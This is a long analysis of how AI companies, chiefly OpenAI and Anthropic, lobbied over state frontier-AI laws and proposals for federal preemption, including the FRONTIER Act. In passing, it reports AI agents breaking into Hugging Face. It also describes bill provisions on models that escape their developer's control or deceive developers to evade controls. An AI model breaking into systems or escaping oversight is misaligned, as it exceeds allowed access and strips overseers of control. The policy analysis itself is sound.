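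By March 2025 OpenAI wanted the federal government to override state AI laws. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) describes OpenAI's proposal to the Trump administration, under which AI companies could join a voluntary partnership that gave them a single point of contact for federal agencies and an easier route to government contracts. OpenAI was asking for preemption without new federal obligations, since joining was optional and would have been mostly a benefit to the companies.

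That August, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI tried to persuade the state to soften its own rules. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code and was already working with CAISI, a federal agency, so the proposal would have let it comply with California's law without doing anything new.

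The European code was a serious commitment because EU rules are broader than any of the state laws. But a developer could have chosen a federal agreement instead, which might have required very little. Either way, California would have had no requirement of its own to enforce. The final SB 53 gave OpenAI only a small part of what it wanted, by letting the state recognise equivalent federal standards for incident reports.

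### Why OpenAI turned to the states

In May 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Bordelon that he would still prefer a federal law. But he expected California, New York and Illinois, which he called "deep blue states that tend to be more regulatory-oriented", to regulate AI regardless of what OpenAI did. The open question "was what kind" of regulation they would adopt. He said that if those states copied one another, they could create "the standards that we originally called for at the federal level".

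The last remark is generous to OpenAI, which had asked for a voluntary arrangement only 14 months earlier. The rest is good evidence for the first half of the forcing claim, since OpenAI's own chief lobbyist said the company accepted regulation because it expected the states to impose it. But OpenAI responded by trying to shape the state laws while its industry's push for a federal law was failing. It did not offer Congress a deal in which it would accept safety duties in exchange for relief.

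In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, over his work on SB 53. Calvin told Bordelon that the company had worked to weaken both SB 1047 and SB 53, and had pressed Governor Hochul to align New York's law with California's. Newsom's office denied that any one group had engineered his decisions.

Calvin expected OpenAI to try to remove the audits from the Illinois bill and was surprised when it endorsed them. He described its earlier lobbying as "extremely reactive and haphazard", and thought Illinois looked more like "a deliberate reset". His assessment carries some weight because he had good reason to be suspicious of OpenAI. Anthropic was supporting a competing Illinois bill at that point, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy*. Both companies ended up backing SB 315.

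### OpenAI's federal blueprint

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for Congress to adopt the duties common to the three state laws and then add to them. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year, as Illinois was about to require, and protect unreleased model weights against theft. Organisations certified by CAISI would carry out periodic technical assessments of companies above a certain level of capability.

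The largest addition was mandatory government testing. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. No state requires this. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a staff shortage, the developer could release the model without penalty.

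With this framework in place, Congress would override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States would keep their powers over matters such as child protection, electricity and education.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined the plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and found that OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the safeguards meant to replace state law. Many of those safeguards depend on tests and qualified auditors that don't exist yet. If Congress overrode the states before CAISI was ready, neither the states nor the federal government would have a working law for a time. OpenAI's wording partly addresses this, since it puts the federal framework first, but it doesn't specify whether "in place" means Congress has passed the law or CAISI can do the testing.

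Khan also objected to the deadline rule because it would make the testing requirement weakest when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI could evaluate two models a month and four developers each submitted one in the same month, two models could go on sale untested. Khan suggested giving CAISI a limited extension in such cases. Khan also suggested that government staff do the assessments themselves, which seems practical with only about five frontier developers.

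Despite its gaps, the blueprint was a big change from OpenAI's position in March 2025. OpenAI was now asking for mandatory audits and testing for itself and its competitors.

### How far OpenAI wanted states to go

Nine days after Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, Lehane listed what state frontier laws should contain: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that adding much more would lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of state laws. He also wrote that states should not be asked to manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. That would presumably rule out letting a state decide whether a model was safe enough to release, which SB 1047 and New York's original bill would have allowed.

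Less than two months later, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills that were waiting for Newsom's decision. Nair (2026), in *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills*, lists them:

- SB 813, on independent assessments of AI risks
- AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors
- SB 1119, on child safety and parental controls
- AB 1864, on safeguards against biological threats involving AI

The first two fit Lehane's July list, and he had always left child safety to the states. The biological threats bill is harder to reconcile with the list, because OpenAI had argued since 2024 that such threats were a federal matter. Either the company had changed its mind about the limit on state authority, or it did not think this bill gave the state much power.

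Newsom signed AB 1405. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, it creates a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and is meant to stop unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. The law addresses part of the problem Bullock found in Illinois, where no agency has explicit power to decide who is qualified.

On the day of the endorsements, Lehane also urged Congress to pass a frontier safety law before it adjourned. Semafor reported that he wanted "meaningful action over policy perfection". Nair adds that OpenAI wanted the federal rules to apply only to the leading labs and to exempt start-ups and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

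Nair sees all this as an attempt to build a "regulatory moat" of compliance costs that only large companies can afford. The exemption for start-ups weakens that argument. Khan argues more convincingly that a growing company would face the audits and testing just as it tried to join the leaders.

### Anthropic's support for stricter state laws

On the same day OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Anthropic gave it lukewarm support. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was "not certain of this", according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). By then, legislators had made changes to the bill that Anthropic had helped influence. Amodei later said in KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that Anthropic had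 "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because its precise tests might have become outdated quickly.

Amodei was therefore willing to accept a bill much stricter than any state has since enacted. No state had passed a frontier AI law by then, so he could not have been responding to pressure from existing laws.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, technology trade groups were lobbying against the bill. OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53* names two, CTA and Chamber of Progress. Anthropic already wanted the bill to go further, with developers publishing more detail about their tests and regulators having the power to update the rules. It also worried that a threshold based on computing power might miss some dangerous models.

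In 2026 Anthropic's strategy was for each state to go further than the last. *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026) summarises Politico's reporting that, after California, the company supported the New York and Illinois laws, and then a Massachusetts proposal to make leading AI companies hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general would enforce the requirement. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state policy work, said of transparency and self-reporting that "we don't believe [they] are sufficient anymore."

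Some of the pressure on OpenAI came from Anthropic, a competitor that was lobbying states to keep raising their requirements. Anthropic may have done this because it thought the risks were growing, because it already followed stricter practices than its rivals and would lose less from new rules, or for both reasons. In any case, its lobbying gave OpenAI more reason to expect stricter state laws and therefore to want a federal ceiling.

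Anthropic never presented state laws as its first choice. When it published the safety framework that SB 53 required in December 2025, it repeated that it had long wanted a federal standard.

### Anthropic's June 2026 framework

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic (2026) published its own plan for a federal law. The plan covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The rules would apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would prevent a company from avoiding the rules by delaying its sales.

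Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, they would also have to start engaging an independent evaluator, who would get access to their best models and publish a review. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government might rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, so they could far exceed the $3 million maximum in New York and Illinois.

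Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. It offered Congress several ways to do this. In one version, a federal agency could act against a developer for any of four reasons:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- Its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
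- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could fine the company, stop it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model that people were already using. Anthropic also suggested limits on this power. For example, Congress could require the agency to go to court each time or forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk.

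Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Anthropic's proposals as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. They also went further than the states in most respects, but they would have given companies 15 days to report a critical incident, as California does, while New York and Illinois had settled on 72 hours.

Anthropic wrote in its plan that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal rules met or exceeded "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, federal law should override state law only on the specific subjects it covered. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) treated this as a response to President Trump, who was asking Congress to supersede state rules.

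Under the forcing claim, legislators refuse to give up state laws without safety duties in return, and companies eventually accept those duties. In this case, Anthropic made the demand itself, and it explained its change of view mainly by what models could now do. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities and that transparency alone was no longer enough.

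### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) sets out when the bill would let the government block a model. The government could do so only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

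Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and that no other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators would register with the department and examine developers' models, but developers could pay them.

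Safety advocates reacted angrily. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism, comparing the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock expected evaluators to compete by being lenient, as he had predicted for auditors in Illinois.

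The rules for blocking a model drew even stronger objections. A court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin noticed that the draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than now.

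Hashim found improvements in the draft over the House bill, including better rules on company security and ways to deal with escaped models and automated AI research. But the draft overrode the state laws and didn't let the Commerce Department strengthen the draft's rules, so Congress would have to pass a new law to respond if the risks grew.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's circulated bill |
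|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | CAISI tests the most capable models before release, and auditors visit every year | Independent evaluators review risk reports and publish their findings | Independent evaluators examine companies and models periodically |
| Standards for evaluators | CAISI sets them | The government develops them, perhaps with licences | None, and evaluators certify themselves |
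| Blocking a model | The government cannot | The government can, with several possible limits | Only a federal court can, and only for an imminent risk |
| State frontier laws | Congress overrides them once the federal framework is in place | Congress overrides them only where it enacts rules at least as strong as the framework | Congress overrides them and bars states from suspending models |

An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". This is partly right, because the June framework had listed court enforcement as one option. But the framework also let the agency act when a developer skipped its evaluation or hired an unqualified evaluator, even if no disaster was imminent, and it called for the government to develop standards for evaluators. The bill was clearly weaker than the framework, so by Anthropic's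 own published test, Congress should not have overridden the states in exchange for it.

Hashim argues that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from an executive branch that had singled it out. He quotes Zvi Mowshowitz's view that the company feared enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. Anthropic had some grounds for this fear. It announced that in 2026 the government had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

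A company may be willing to pay for audits but still resist giving a hostile administration the power to stop its products, so this fear could affect a deal as much as compliance costs do. The state laws carry no comparable risk, because none of them lets an official block a release. Anthropic could therefore have had good reason to prefer the existing state laws to the strong federal law it said it wanted.

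After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said on 7 December that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, that his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, and that he had not read it. He called the preemption too broad and said the company's position hadn't changed.

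That may all be true, but Anthropic's negotiators had written a text that gave up state laws in exchange for less than the company publicly demanded, and members of Congress had seen it.

In late October, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* relayed a report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the three senators' agreement on hold. The report suggests that a single developer could delay a federal deal, though the headline doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted stronger or narrower rules.

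### Amodei's November proposals

Amodei published five principles for AI legislation on 30 November, a few weeks after Democrats won control of both chambers. He warned against trusting technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. Under this proposal, the government could block the training of a dangerous model. A company that had built a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. In December, Amodei opposed a unilateral pause by the industry but said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, according to EconoTimes.

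Two of the essay's proposals go beyond Anthropic's June framework, which covered the release and use of models but did not propose halting their training or imposing a waiting period. They also go far beyond anything in the state laws. A delay of two or three months could harm a leading developer much more than an audit would, particularly if a foreign competitor did not have to wait. Anthropic also listed steps it had already taken voluntarily towards the principles, which makes the proposals somewhat more credible.

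Opponents will probably argue again that strict rules protect large companies from small ones. David Sacks has warned that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic evidently intended to keep pressing the states while it waited for a federal law. Amodei said in December that he would personally lobby for AI rules in the states as well as in Congress.

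### Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the investors

Google DeepMind and Microsoft had adopted voluntary safety frameworks before SB 53 passed, so they probably had little to fear from the law's basic requirements. Google was nonetheless spending money on state politics. By May 2026, super PACs backed by Google and Meta had spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature, Bordelon reports. (A super PAC is a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it doesn't coordinate with a candidate.)

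That is more per race than the $1 million maximum fine for violating SB 53. Companies do not spend this much to avoid such fines, so they presumably care about future laws. But the legislature also decides many other issues that matter to Google and Meta, including privacy and children's use of social media. Gizmodo cites an estimate that technology companies spent about $40 million on lobbying in California in 2025.

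xAI took a different route. Besides publishing as little as SB 53 seems to allow, it went to court against AI laws in Colorado and Minnesota that have nothing to do with frontier safety. Lawsuits of this kind can remove a state law without any federal safety rules replacing it.

The super PAC network Leading the Future was the most direct threat to the politicians behind the state AI laws. By May 2026 it had spent well over $1 million opposing Alex Bores's campaign for the US House. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of its funders, and he and Andreessen Horowitz also funded Nathan Leamer's advocacy group.

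OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law in the same month that Bordelon reported that donations from its president, Brockman, were being used against Bores, the sponsor of New York's law. The endorsement and the donations are compatible if the aim is to keep state laws at a level the company can tolerate. OpenAI can accept a bill it helped to shape, while a legislator elsewhere considering a harsher one has to take into account what happened to Bores. However, Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's, and his aims may differ from those of the company's lobbyists.

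Anthropic had its own allies in these contests. Tokmakov describes the two companies as working through rival super PAC networks.

### Who still wanted bare preemption

By June 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly rejected preempting state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. OpenAI had wanted this kind of preemption in March 2025, but now proposed creating federal duties first. The White House still asked for it in its March 2026 framework, which offered nothing to replace the state frontier laws.

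The aims of Leading the Future and its investors are harder to pin down. Their spending against Bores is consistent with wanting bare preemption, a lax federal ceiling, or merely weaker state laws. The same is true of Google's and Meta's spending in California. Axios reported that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had supported Amodei's September call to slow AI development. This is weak evidence of what either company would accept in a federal law, because a person can support a slowdown and still want Congress to override the states.

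### Acceptance or a way to limit regulation

Of all the companies, OpenAI best fits the claim that state laws push AI companies to accept a federal safety standard. It first asked for federal preemption of state laws with no safety requirements attached, then offered to accept audits and compulsory testing in return for a federal standard that states could not exceed. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had stopped trying to avoid regulation because of the states. OpenAI published the offer before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the break-in cannot explain the offer.

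OpenAI still conceded fairly little in its offer. Illinois was about to require the audits anyway. Testing by CAISI was new, but OpenAI already worked with CAISI voluntarily, and a test that cannot stop a release is far less burdensome than one that can. This is roughly what one would expect if state laws gave companies a modest reason to bargain. By May 2026, OpenAI had also endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, which Senator Blackburn wanted as part of a deal on preemption, so the company may have been preparing to make more than one kind of concession to win votes.

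Anthropic, by contrast, accepted binding rules before any state had passed them, and it proposed stronger rules as its models became more capable. State laws might have made its rivals more willing to join it, but they didn't persuade Anthropic. Its draft bill is even evidence against such an effect, since the company asked for less once it had to specify which powers the federal government would get.

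Tokmakov argues that both companies have accepted state law as the permanent way to regulate AI, and that matching state laws are a substitute for a federal one. This overstates OpenAI's position, because the blueprint asks Congress to override those laws. Lehane's warnings about "policy creep" also suggest that he wants state regulation to stop at a certain point.

OpenAI has come to support stricter state laws. In 2025 it pressed New York not to go beyond California's requirements, but in 2026 it supported Illinois when that state did so, and then supported four more bills in California. If OpenAI had only wanted to limit regulation, it would have fought the Illinois audits, as Calvin expected it to. It seems to have accepted disclosure and auditing as a normal part of business while trying to keep control over whether to release a model. Its June blueprint would give neither the federal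 government nor the states that power.

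## What Congress offered in exchange for overriding state laws

Between June and November 2026, members of Congress worked on four plans for federal frontier safety rules. Three of them initially included an override of state laws. By late November, after the midterms, both plans under way in the House would have let stronger state laws stand. As of early December, neither chamber had voted on any of the four.

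### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, which invites comments before anyone introduces a bill. According to Bullock, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to back an override of state AI laws. Trahan, who had wanted more oversight of AI, agreed to a broad override, while Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted substantial federal safety duties.

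Much of the draft's safety content came from state laws. Bullock found that parts of the draft's transparency section repeat SB 53 almost word for word. Like those laws, the draft required safety frameworks, a report with each new model, and incident reports.

The draft was in places weaker than the laws it would have replaced. It gave companies 15 days to report most incidents, which is longer than New York and Illinois allow, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum, it left out the ownership filings that both states require. But it was stricter about which incidents counted, since a company would have had to report a serious security failure even if nobody had been hurt.

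The largest addition was a system of outside verifiers. Within a year of the law's passage, every large developer would have had to hire an organisation licensed by CAISI, and it would have needed a new assessment every six months. Illinois's auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, but these verifiers would also have judged whether its precautions were good enough. If a framework promised only to "consider" testing a model for help with biological weapons, and the company considered it and decided not to, an Illinois auditor would have no violation to report, but a federal verifier could still report that the company was taking too much risk.

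The draft was vague about what would happen after a bad report. CAISI could penalise a company that failed to hire a verifier or withheld records from it. Bullock pointed out that a company could avoid those penalties and still ignore the verifier's recommendations. He also criticised the whistleblower section, which protected employees who reported a breach of federal law but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law.

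The draft would have made CAISI a regulator, separate from the standards agency that houses it. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, puts CAISI's budget under the draft at $100 million a year, compared with $15 million now, and says it could have paid technical experts more than the normal federal scale. The draft only authorised the $100 million, so Congress would still have had to vote the money each year. The Commerce Department could also have set minimum standards for safety frameworks, a power California lacks.

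States would have kept a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could have requested companies' confidential reports and sued companies that broke the federal rules, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. California could therefore have kept policing frontier developers, but under federal rules.

In return, the draft would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Trahan's office said the time limit would force Congress to revisit the subject. Only the override would have expired, so unless Congress extended it, states could then have added stricter requirements while the federal ones stayed in force.

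### Which state laws the draft would have overridden

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, turning their main duties into national ones. It listed only two laws as preempted, both from California. AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. SB 942, which the draft would have overridden in part, requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video.

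The word "federalize" was a euphemism for stripping the three frontier laws of their force, and it may have confused people. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override state frontier laws, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could override all three. DLA Piper's reading fits the text better, because writing a safety framework and testing a model before release are central parts of developing the model.

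The draft offered very little in exchange for overriding state watermarking rules. It directed a federal standards agency to develop voluntary guidelines in place of California's compulsory rule. Even by Trahan's own account, this part of the bill overrode state law without imposing a federal duty in its place, although the rest of the bill did impose real duties.

Bullock thought courts would strike down far more than Trahan's list suggested. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts have no direct precedent for interpreting it. It is narrower than "relating to", which can override even state laws loosely connected to the subject. But it is broader than "expressly regulates", the wording of a federal law on spam email, which covers only state laws that explicitly name the subject.

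He expected courts to look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs, and federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court found that the sales ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. If it had upheld the ban, any state could have regulated slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat they produced in ways it disliked.

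A similar problem arises with AI. The draft preserved state laws on what happens after a model's release, but defined "development" to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Suppose a state bans chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves. If a company can comply by adding a filter to its app, the law probably survives. If it can comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the law as a rule about development and override it.

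Bullock thought several laws besides AB 2013 would almost certainly be overridden, including Colorado's replacement for its discrimination law, some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions, and a Texas law that bans developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office had said that laws on such material would survive if they applied generally. The Texas provision applies specifically to AI, so that exemption probably wouldn't have covered it.

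This reading is plausible but uncertain. Bullock acknowledges that the federal statutes in the older cases had broader wording than the draft, which makes those cases a weaker guide. The Future of Privacy Forum agreed that laws affecting both development and use would be hard to classify. A sponsor's Q&A would not settle the matter, because judges start from the text of a law.

Bullock worried more about losing future state laws than existing ones. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, states could not have enforced new laws on AI development until the end of 2029, however dangerous models became. He also thought the trade was politically unwise, because the draft threatened popular child-safety laws and offered their supporters no child-safety rules in return.

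Bullock said much of the opposition would disappear if the sponsors overrode only the kinds of state law that the federal duties would replace. Seven weeks after releasing the draft, the sponsors limited the override in roughly this way.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four colleagues, making three sponsors from each party. It left out the earlier draft's sections on education, jobs and other subjects and concentrated on frontier models. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers of models above 10^26 operations into three groups, with thresholds measured over the previous three years:

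- Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and hire an independent auditor every year.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate.

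These thresholds cover some companies that face lighter requirements under the state laws. A start-up that had earned $60 million and spent $2 billion over three years would need a safety framework under the bill, but not under the state laws, which require one only above $500 million in annual revenue. Conversely, a profitable company that had trained one frontier model and spent only $900 million on AI would need a framework under California law but not under the bill, which would also stop states from requiring one.

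A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. This official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by publishing almost nothing. The deadline for reporting incidents fell from the draft's 15 days to 72 hours, matching New York and Illinois. Companies would have to report any theft of model weights or loss of control, even if no one was hurt. They would also have to report any serious case of a model deceiving its developer to escape controls.

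The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could extend the law to cover those models. The bill also gives the new office no specific budget. It charges large developers a registration fee, but this covers only the cost of the register.

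Licensing verifiers deals with much of the problem Bullock saw in Illinois. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to carry unacceptable risks. But companies would still choose their own verifiers, and the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so holding them accountable would depend mainly on the government's willingness to revoke licences.

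A company could still reject a verifier's advice. It would have two weeks to explain its plans, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether they were enough. The government would receive both the original report and the verifier's opinion of the response. The bill would fine a company for failing to respond or for misleading the government, but not directly for refusing to fix a problem. The Under Secretary could perhaps close this gap by regulation, since the bill calls for rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

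If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could then stop the model.

### The power to stop a model

No state frontier law lets an official stop a release. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk would have to come from one of a few sources, such as help making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

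The secretary could first suspend the model for up to 45 days with a provisional order. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. To keep the model suspended, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings.

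Courts could not review a provisional order on its merits until a final order replaced it, though a company could still challenge the law as unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose about six weeks of business before a judge considered whether its model was dangerous. The bill Anthropic circulated would have required the government to persuade a court first. Breaking an order under the FRONTIER Act could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to 10 years in prison.

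The same section would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk without following this procedure. That would make it harder to repeat the export control order against Anthropic, which Bullock said gave the company no due process, although officials could try to justify a similar order on other grounds. A company that supported the FRONTIER Act might therefore want this protection more than relief from SB 53.

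### How the FRONTIER Act narrowed the override

The bill dropped the phrase "specifically regulating" and listed three subjects on which states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers:

- disclosure about catastrophic risks
- outside audits and verification
- incident reporting

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the list matches the areas the bill would regulate, and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. States would keep their laws on protecting children from AI, general laws on matters such as fraud, and rules for how their own agencies use AI. A dispute like the one over the Texas law would be much less likely.

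Because the clause uses the word "new", a state could argue that it doesn't cover SB 53's duties, which were already in force. The sponsors clearly meant to override those duties, and the clause bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. Still, more careful drafting would have removed the doubt.

The change may also affect laws that states have yet to pass. The June draft covered decisions about whether a model was safe enough to deploy, so it would almost certainly have blocked a state ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one in New York's original bill. The FRONTIER Act's list doesn't mention release bans. The Act would block a state from requiring a licence or certificate before release, but a simple ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk seems to fall outside all three subjects on the list. A court might still overturn such a ban for interfering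 with the federal system of emergency orders.

If the bill still let states pass release bans, developers would remain exposed to the kind of state law they have most reason to fear. The narrower override made the bill easier for supporters of state laws to accept but less valuable to developers.

The override became stronger in another respect, because it no longer expired. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that it would restrict states permanently. It also objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations and left the first decision about releasing a risky model to the company.

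ARI's most practical objection was that state laws would lose their force as soon as the bill became law, because it sets no later start date for the override, while many of the federal duties would come later. If Congress had passed it on 1 January 2027, California could no longer have enforced its rules on safety frameworks after that day, but the federal duty to publish a framework would not have begun until 1 January 2028. The first verifiers would have started work later still, because the bill gives the largest developers a year after the government licenses the first suitable organisation. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready.

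Bullock, who had judged the June draft harmful on balance, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". The quotation comes from *What They're Saying*, a collection of favourable comments from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The page also includes reservations from several of the bill's admirers, and Bullock himself thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill as light-touch. The two views are compatible because the bill's requirements are demanding but apply to only a few companies.

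The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill was still in committee when attention moved to the Senate.

### The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks

By September, Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, were negotiating their own Senate bill, but they published no text. The known terms come from aides, a lobbyist and others who spoke to Reuters, so those terms may reflect what some negotiators wanted more than what all three had agreed on.

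The bill would have created a duty of care, requiring developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps. Unlike a disclosure law, a duty of care would require the precautions to be adequate.

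The government could also have blocked the release of some models, and companies could have challenged its decision in federal court. In return, Congress would have overridden state AI laws. If these terms had survived, Congress would have replaced mild state laws with a duty to prevent harm and a power to block releases. That combination is closer to SB 1047, the strict California bill that Newsom vetoed, than to any law a state has enacted.

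Several disagreements held up the talks. According to Stan, the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts who would check and test their models. The senators also had not decided how much power the government would have to block a release.

Opposition also came from outside the group. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns on 9 September. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, treated the differences over how far to go as a sign that the bill would be difficult to pass, although it was still the most likely to pass that year.

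Congress also had little time. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess to focus on child safety. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms had almost gone. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told them that an AI bill would be "impossible" before the elections and probably in the weeks after them. He was pushing a much smaller bill that would require an AI "kill switch" controlled by the companies.

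The talks continued until at least late October, when the reported disagreements with Anthropic held them up. It is hard to say which obstacle mattered most, but the reported disputes were mainly about testing and government power. This suggests that overriding state laws was not the only obstacle and perhaps not the largest. If so, federal duties could fail even when both parties are willing to discuss preemption.

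### The move to a federal floor

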